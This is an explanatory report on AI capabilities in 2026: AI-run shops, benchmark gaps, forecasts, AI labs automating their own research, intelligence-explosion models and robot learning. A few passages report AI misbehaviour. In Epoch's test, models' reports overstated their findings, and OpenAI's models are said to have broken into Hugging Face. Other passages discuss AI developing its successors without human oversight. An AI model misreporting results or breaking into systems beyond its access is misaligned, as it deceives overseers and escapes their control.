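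The shop's manager, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received a $100,000 budget and instructions to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, conducted about 20 job interviews, and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. It also bought too many toilet seats for the shop's bathroom and put the extras up for sale.

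In about three months, the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for only $22,500 of that, so the shop would have lost money even without rent. Wiblin thinks Luna handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term strategic planning. Things had not improved by September, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which describes a shop with no customers, nothing useful to buy and fast-growing losses.

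Luna was also slow to deal with a problem employee. It had written an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, another employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

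Luna could apply its rule once someone reminded it of the rule. A benchmark question about whether to dismiss a worker with this record would have served as that reminder, and Luna would probably have answered it correctly. But as a manager, Luna had to remember the policy itself, notice the pattern and decide that it was time to act.

The agents' particular mistakes are better evidence of their abilities than the businesses' losses, because the mistakes show that the agents can set up a business but have trouble keeping track of one. The losses are harder to interpret. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, rents in San Francisco are very high, and Andon Labs didn't open similar businesses with human managers for comparison. Other factors help the agents, since press coverage probably brings in curious customers and staff step in when an agent breaks its rules.

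### Whether the gap is closing

Wiblin considers one of the most important open questions about AI to be whether the gap between its performance on verifiable work and on messy work is shrinking. Agents have clearly improved at messy work, going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" in Wiblin's words. But they have also improved at verifiable work, and there is no common scale for comparing the two improvements.

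The table measures the same results in two reasonable ways. SWE-bench Verified represents verifiable work. The other two tests are closer to messy work, although neither is as messy as running a café. The last column shows how far each score moved towards its target, which is $63,000 for Vending-Bench 2 and 100% for the others.

| Test | Change in best score | Multiplied by | Part of the gap closed |
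| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60% to nearly 100% in a year | less than 2 | nearly all |
| Vending-Bench 2 | about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year | 10 | about 15% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months | 6 | about 14% |

Verifiable work appears to be pulling further ahead of messy work when progress is measured by how much of the gap to a perfect score has closed. Measuring how many times each score has multiplied makes messy work appear to be catching up fast, but this favors low scores, which can multiply many times, while a score of 60% can't even double.

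A common way around this problem is to compare the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), which have no upper limit. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's odds rose about sevenfold in eight months, a rate of about twentyfold a year. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds rose 16-fold if "nearly 100%" means 96%, and 66-fold if it means 99%. Messy work improved slightly faster than verifiable work in the first case, but much more slowly in the second. A few faulty questions in the benchmark could therefore reverse the conclusion.

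METR's time horizon doesn't help much either. In July, Wiblin put its growth at eightfold a year, slightly less than the tenfold rise in the Vending-Bench 2 balance. But nobody knows whether an eightfold rise in hours of programming is easier or harder to achieve than a tenfold rise in vending profits.

The question matters because the answer would help show how far training on verifiable tasks carries over to other work. If it carries over well, companies could reach human-level performance at messy work by doing more of what they do now. Ruthenis expects it to carry over badly, in which case AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre manager. Wiblin notes that the AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments but have not published it. Outsiders can't work it out from the scores alone, because a better result on design commissions, for example, might come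 from general progress or from training on design.

A fairer comparison would keep the task the same and change only how messy it is. Researchers could write one version with complete instructions, and another in which the agent has to find some of that information in old emails and ask a colleague for the rest. If scores dropped less from the clean version to the messy one with each new generation of models, the gap would be closing.

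AA-Briefcase offers a rough hint that more capable models may cope better with scattered information, which is one part of messy work. Its strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell more. But the checks that need many files may also be harder in other ways, and the tasks don't require persuading colleagues.

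### What forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

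Both dates assume that AI reaches this milestone this century. If the panel seriously doubted that it would, the medians would be later without that assumption. For example, a forecaster who sees an 80% chance of AI reaching the milestone this century, and gives 2050 as the median date if it does, sees only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050.

The milestone is also much stricter than AI being able to do most jobs. It requires AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation. If AI outdid the best accountants and translators in 2030 but the best psychotherapists only in 2050, the answer would be 2050. A forecaster could give that date and still expect AI to be able to do many whole jobs within a few years.

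Panels like this have underestimated AI before. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The 2026 poll also took place before the autumn's mathematical results and Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index, both of which might have brought some of the forecast dates forward.

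That record is a reason to expect the milestone sooner than the panel does, but perhaps not much sooner. The olympiad has clear questions and marked answers, and AI has surprised forecasters most on tasks of that kind. It is less clear whether they also underestimate progress at messy work. Wiblin, who was surprised by how soon coding agents became useful, counted their continuing trouble with messy work as the only evidence in 2026 for AGI arriving later.

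### What would show that AI can hold a job

Wiblin would consider it a very big change if the café or the shop became profitable and competed successfully with human-run businesses. One profitable shop could be misleading, though, because customers might come to see the AI, a good location might make up for bad decisions, or engineers might keep correcting the agent's mistakes.

A more convincing experiment would give AI agents an ordinary job, such as office manager or contracts lawyer, for a year at 20 or more companies. Each agent would have the budget, access and colleagues a new employee would get, and would have to work out for itself what needed doing. Researchers would compare the agents with people doing the same job at similar companies. The companies would judge both by what they normally care about, such as costs, missed deadlines and whether clients stay.

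The experimenters would also have to record every time a person stepped in. New employees need help too, so the agents could have some, but they should need no more than people do, and less as the year goes on. Luna's handling of the late employee would count against it, because Andon Labs had to start the process. If the agents did about as well as the average person under these conditions, AI would have gained a function by the strictest count, which is by role.

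Employers may produce evidence that AI can do a whole job before researchers do. If a company cuts its contracts lawyers from ten to two, that shows only that AI can do many of a lawyer's tasks, since the remaining two may be choosing the work, handling exceptions and talking to everyone else. The evidence would be stronger if companies left the last post empty, didn't pass its duties to other staff, and still didn't need to hire anyone a year or two later.

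## How far AI can improve itself

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, AI could learn to do other jobs much sooner than its past progress suggests. But AI could do much, or even all, of a company's research without causing progress to keep accelerating.

### Five types of self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. It can mean that AI speeds up human researchers who still make the decisions, or that AI does research alone, from choosing a question to delivering a better model. It can also mean a loop that keeps accelerating because each gain in AI's ability leads to another at least as large. Naam therefore divides the term into five types.

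| Type | What AI does | Naam's verdict in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Makes human researchers and engineers more productive | happening |
| 2 | Works with some autonomy, for example by training a smaller model | happening |
| 3 | Works with more autonomy | no clear evidence, though Alibaba has made strong claims |
| 4 | Works with the most autonomy, but with diminishing returns | not seen yet |
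| 5 | Improves itself in a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence | unlikely without a major conceptual breakthrough |

In Types 2 to 4, AI works more and more independently, but each improvement still takes more effort than the last. Only Type 5 has increasing returns. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway loop.

OpenAI has provided an example of Type 2. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself after a fairly vague prompt. This is impressive research work, but Sol improved a weaker model and has not yet improved on itself.

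How people define AI self-improvement affects policy. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, opposes letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. It also warns that fear of this could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although researchers have used AI this way for years.

### What OpenAI measures

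In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

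OpenAI's researchers use agents a lot. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at public prices. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

Running time measures research input, not output. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too. Changes in how researchers get help are easier to interpret. They now post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments. Agents have taken over some of that troubleshooting, but high-level planning still makes up very little of what they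 write.

The company's most useful data show how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. According to Naam, agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. On tasks of about 15 minutes, their unaided success rate was 80%. Agents could do far more with help. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed needed at least one human intervention.

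This explains how OpenAI can have an "intern" that does several days' work but can't work unsupervised for an afternoon. An agent that finishes a three-day task after someone corrects its course four times meets the company's definition. An AI that did research alone would have to complete many tasks in a row. If it had an 86% chance of success at each short task, and nobody repaired its failures, it would complete ten in a row only about 22% of the time and twenty about 5% of the time.

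Naam compares the 15 minutes with the much longer times benchmarks suggest. A rule of thumb for converting Epoch's index into METR's time horizons gives GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario forecast 11 hours by July, 44 times as long. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks and forecasts imply.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Researchers may step in because a hint is quicker than waiting, even when the agent would have succeeded eventually. They may also give agents vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out sessions where the outcome was unclear. Naam acknowledges that METR's tasks differ from those at OpenAI.

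### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

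Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code increases research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the estimate has to account for the other work. In one common economic model, output is the product of the amounts of each kind of work, each raised to the power of its share of the total. If coding's share were a third, eight times as much code would multiply a researcher's output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone more than double output in all the standard models considered, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before.

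Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the proviso is doubtful. Anthropic believes Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers', but also reports that people use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so probably nobody would have done it. Such low-priority repairs are useful, but they don't bring the next model forward by four years.

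Claude does best when a person has set the goal. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Another experiment gave agents more freedom. They studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000.

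The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which is a serious limitation because a method that works only on small models can't improve the next large one.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had made poor decisions. The rise from one model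 to the next is more informative, because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments.

Anthropic still sees a large gap in AI's ability to choose goals, and another of its charts is consistent with this. According to Naam, AI now collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but none have reached the highest level of automation.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

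In October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory put this down to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

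Google's leaders have sounded more excited. That same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

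These statements may not contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps to build its successors, which includes Naam's Type 1, and may have had newer models in mind. But until Google publishes newer figures, the October finding is the better evidence of how much AI has changed the company's pace, because it came from measurements rather than an interview.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

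Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic's rules require stronger protections once its AI has sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one year. In an August risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to check.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined test scores for unreleased models, training data, spending on agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled, which is right at the threshold. Shortly before METR published this estimate, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional.

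The estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's own published estimates had also been lower, at 1.7 times in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae.

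METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI, so AI makes the company roughly two thirds faster. At the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, the same share implies that AI makes the company about 23% faster. At the high end, a pace of 3, AI more than doubles its speed.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain in one person's speed doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier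 poll, in which the median estimate was four times. It considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as that figure implies if taken literally, which is as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour on the clock, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding.

Anthropic redacted so much of the roughly 100-page report that METR could only describe its access and state which of its conclusions depended on hidden material. Of the two main numbers, the 1.9 comes from benchmark scores that METR could discuss publicly. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the other, the 80%, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

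Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave critics with little to check. Some critics, including Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, complained of a lack of rigour or argued that spending on computing power had grown even faster than capability.

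METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. It also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. METR has therefore found strong signs of Type 1 at one company, but only hints of the more autonomous types.

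### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have tested whether agents can do AI research alone, with mostly poor results. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two papers, but experts who had written unpublished papers on the same questions rejected both. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in the same ways.

The study is part of CRUX, a Princeton project described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Project members wrote down their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain the results away. Judges who have spent months on a question know where an approach will go wrong, though they may also prefer answers like their own. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that good engineering is not enough for publishable research.

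In October, Epoch AI gave two models the narrower task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented one as good.

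The agents' failure at Epoch's task seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which agents closed 97% of the gap. Perhaps the most important difference is that many small variations could raise the score on Anthropic's problem, while Epoch asked for a method comparable to one particular human discovery. The two results are compatible if agents are good at searching but unreliable at finding new ideas.

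Testing how well AI chooses what to work on is even harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has a model pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, chance could easily move a score by five points either way, so 60% is only modest evidence of any skill. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored close to 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

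Experts can be wrong about which research will pay off, so agreeing with them is not quite the same as having good judgement. Still, the result counts against the idea that judgement improves automatically as models get better at everything else. The rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test supports that idea, but the test was about the next step in an investigation already under way, which gives a model more to go on than a choice between two proposals. Models may learn to guide ongoing research well before they can choose which research to pursue.

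### Whether each gain makes the next one easier

If AI could do all of a company's research, better AI would supply more research labour, which would speed up progress. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a standard way of modelling this, which comes from the economics of growth:

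rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power can supply. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The faster ideas become harder to find, the higher β is.

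If AI does all the research, its labour is the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β−λ), so progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β. The table gives three invented cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

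| λ | β | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.4 months | 7.9 months | progress accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | progress stays exponential |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 13.8 months | 18.2 months | progress slows down |

AI does all the research in all three cases, and small differences in λ and β determine the outcome. Progress can therefore undergo a lasting slowdown even when research is fully automated. In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter only gradually, so even a self-sustaining loop would not necessarily produce superintelligence within weeks.

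Progress can also speed up without becoming infinite by a fixed date. If the rate of improvement were proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, the number of digits in *A* would grow exponentially. *A* itself would grow far faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

More computing power can make up for ideas that are harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling *C* makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. This may be how the field has kept up its pace so far, but a company can't build data centres as quickly as it can start more agents. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore holds the computing power for experiments constant. In its simulations, the outcome depends partly on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research and whether it then keeps speeding up or slows down. A large jump at the start could bring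 years of ordinary progress in a short time even if the pace fell afterwards.

OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are already scarce. In August it restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, and Astra's share of the company's training experiments fell sharply. Within a week, teams were using about 85% of the freed computing power for other models. With that much demand for chips, automated researchers would often have to wait to run experiments.

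Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this kind and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Their result makes a runaway loop less likely but doesn't rule one out, because β can be well above zero and still be smaller than λ. The model also includes only the amount of labour AI supplies. An AI that became more intelligent as well as cheaper might have ideas that no number of its predecessors would have had, so the model may underestimate the loop.

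### How strong the loop is now

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. On the simplest reading, each gain now leads to another only 10% to 20% as large. At 20%, an improvement of 1 would lead to a further 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, and the total would never exceed 1.25. At 10%, it would never exceed about 1.11. AI would progress somewhat faster, but the effect would fade unless people kept adding improvements of their own.

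Naam assumes that the loop's strength can be estimated from present data, including the OpenAI figures, which show that agents can automate only short pieces of research. He also assumes that returns will keep diminishing, so that each rise in AI's ability speeds up research by a smaller amount, while further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. If agents suddenly became able to run whole research projects, as they became able to write whole programs in late 2025, the loop's strength could no longer be estimated from the old figures.

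When the essay appeared on 27 September, Naam could see no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, weakens the claim that AI has barely changed the pace, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. AI could double a company's pace once and then speed it up no further, which would be a large benefit but not a self-sustaining loop. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much the next gain in ability would speed up the company.

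Another objection is that the estimate, like the trend curves, depends on the choice of axes. The company in the table is invented. If five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 20 points correspond to a 16-fold increase in the time horizon.

| Research effort | Score on the index | 80% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 120 | 16 hours |
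| 100 | 140 | 256 hours |
| 1,000 | 160 | 4,096 hours |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds 20 points and multiplies the time horizon by 16. Returns therefore diminish steeply when measured in points but increase when measured in hours. Depending on which measure a chart uses, it could persuade a reader that the self-improvement loop must fade or that it must explode.

This objection means that neither points nor hours can settle whether Naam is right, because neither measures what feeds back into research. The efficiency of AI software is a better measure, since doubling it yields twice as much AI labour from the same chips. It would be best to measure directly how much each new model shortens the time to the next improvement of a given size. Naam agrees that the field needs better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

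### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks self-improvement is real but "lossy". In *Lossy self-improvement*, he says a runaway loop needs models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that each lead to a bigger one, and a process that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

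Much of this friction arises because agents can automate only narrow research. An agent can work on one measure, such as how well a model predicts text, but a leading model has to get better at many things at once without getting worse at others. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. When Lambert was a doctoral student, many people expected "AutoML", software that searches automatically for better model designs, to transform the field, but it never changed Lambert's own work.

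Agents also get in one another's way. A researcher who goes from no agents to three or four gains a great deal, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a fraction *f* of the work can be shared among *n* workers and the rest can't, the work goes faster by a factor of

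1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90% of research can be split among agents working in parallel, ten agents make it about 5 times as fast, but 1,000 agents make it only about 10 times as fast. Better agents would help more than additional ones, provided they also sped up the other 10%.

Lambert's remaining source of friction is that people decide who gets the chips. A company is unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars of computing power unsupervised, and events this year support that. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

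One reader replied that better models will create better training data, and that mathematics offers an almost unlimited supply of it. This answers part of the objection, because models can practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check. But it doesn't help much with the narrowness that worries Lambert, since a model could become excellent at mathematics without learning which of 20 promising changes to combine in its successor.

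Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress already looks doubtful at Anthropic, whose index rose almost twice as fast after October 2025. But Lambert expected a big step in 2026 as companies improved their whole workflow with AI, so the forecast will be clearly wrong only if the pace keeps increasing after those easy gains run out.

### The case that the loop is near

The best argument that a self-improvement loop is near is that AI research may need less judgement than those who defend its importance suppose. Anthropic points out that ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if people still chose the direction of research, each of them could guide far more work than before.

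Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, argues that AI research is like mathematics because both have quick measures of success and reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by September 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. If Patel is right, the failures in Epoch's test may look as outdated in a year as the mathematical failures of 2023 do now.

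Automated researchers would also work about 10 times as fast as people, by Patel's estimate. They could work all 168 hours of the week, roughly four times as many as an employee. Each could therefore do at least 40 times as much work as an employee, and Patel's own figure is about 50. They could build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as companies have today.

A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for an experiment that needs a week on a large cluster. Patel's argument is strongest for jobs such as building training environments, which now take a lot of labour, and weaker for large training runs, where progress is limited by chips. AI could partly overcome this limit by choosing experiments more carefully, but that requires the kind of judgement that models have been worst at.

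Many insiders expect AI to overcome the remaining obstacles soon. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that most people at the leading laboratories now write all their code through AI, and increasingly use it to test and check that code. According to Hindustan Times, Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks, which are the least automated so far, will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were.

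More experts agree that a loop is possible than that it is near. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, all but two thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Naam and Lambert accept that AI is useful in research but doubt that the loop is strong, and the next few generations of models should help settle their disagreement with Patel. If the loop is closing, Anthropic's pace should keep rising with each new model, even when its computing power isn't growing any faster. If friction dominates, the pace should level off, though higher than before, and researchers should spend more of their time on the decisions and experiments that agents can't speed up.

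## How far robots are from general usefulness

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that five million industrial robots were operating in 2025 and that companies install more than 600,000 a year. Most of these repeat a programmed movement at a fixed station. A generally useful robot could enter a kitchen or workshop it had never seen, take an instruction in ordinary language and do the job. Developers made quick progress towards this in 2026, but in the strictest home trial so far, robots still failed at simple chores nearly half the time.

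### Why robots may not follow language models

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody had a similar store of robot movements. A video of someone folding a towel shows where the cloth goes, but not how hard the fingers press or what a robot with different arms should do. Developers therefore have to create much of their data, often by having people steer robots by remote control while the robots record camera images and joint movements.

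Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, hopes that video of people can fill most of the gap in data. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people a week record everyday activities for the company with a phone app and wearable cameras. They add roughly 50,000 hours of video a day. At that rate, the shortage looks like something money can partly solve, provided that robots can learn enough from watching people.

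Trials are slow too. A laboratory can test a language model on thousands of questions at once. A robot makes one attempt at a time, and somebody then has to put the objects back. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) needed more than 800 runs of 90 seconds to test seven models, and could try each variant of each task only once per model. Many robot studies make about 20 attempts per task. If a robot succeeds in 10 of the 20, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

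Robots also wear out. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down. Nobody would buy it, however good its software. A robot's mistakes can also hurt people. If a humanoid falls on a child, the injury can't be reversed the way a programmer can reverse a software agent's bad edit.

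### How a robot learns to move

The leading robot models are called *vision-language-action models*. Developers usually start with a model that can already interpret images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. At each moment in a recording, the model receives the recent camera images and joint positions, *o*, and an instruction, *C*. It has to predict the next short stretch of movement, *a*. Training adjusts the weights to increase

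log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

where π is the probability the model gives to the movement the robot actually made. This is much like predicting the next word, except that the output is a series of motor commands.

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a recent model from Physical Intelligence, a start-up that wants one model to control any robot. The model has about 5 billion weights, of which about 4 billion are in the part that interprets images and text and 860 million are in an "action expert" that produces the movements. Most of the robots it controls receive 50 commands a second.

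Some recordings show clumsy work or failures, and a model that imitates them all equally learns a blend of good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can then learn from poor attempts, and a user can still ask it to work quickly and carefully. To test the labels, the team trained eight models to fold laundry, with and without labels, on four sets of recordings that ranged from the best 30% to all of them. The models with labels kept improving as the sets grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, while adding poorer recordings could make a model without labels worse.

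For a robot, generalising can mean doing a familiar chore around unfamiliar furniture, adjusting its grip to an object it hasn't handled before, combining known movements into a new task, or using a different body. Small changes can affect performance a lot. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that generalist robot models usually handle new lighting or backgrounds better than a moved camera or different starting positions.

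According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test it folded shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry recordings from those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The operators worked by remote control, so this doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands.

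An air fryer test shows how far the model can go beyond its recordings. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company had recorded no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It found only two of its own recordings that involved an air fryer, both of a robot closing one, along with some from an outside collection. When someone simply told the robot to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to supply the steps automatically, and the robot could do the task without a coach. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain which tasks are new to the robot's model, because related movements may be hidden in the data under other labels.

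### Trials and demonstrations

A demonstration shows that a robot has succeeded at least once, and a controlled trial measures how often it succeeds. Regular workplace use also tests whether the robot is fast and durable enough to be worth having.

| Evidence | Robot or model | Work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Figure's Helix 02 | unloading a dishwasher | completed on video |
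| Developer's trial | Figure's Helix 2.5 | three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% success |
| Developer's trial | π0.7 | folding shirts with unfamiliar arms | 80% success |
| Trial on working production lines | Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5 | sorting car parts into trays | 96% success |
| Ten-month factory pilot | Figure 02 | positioning metal parts for welding | about 72 parts an hour |
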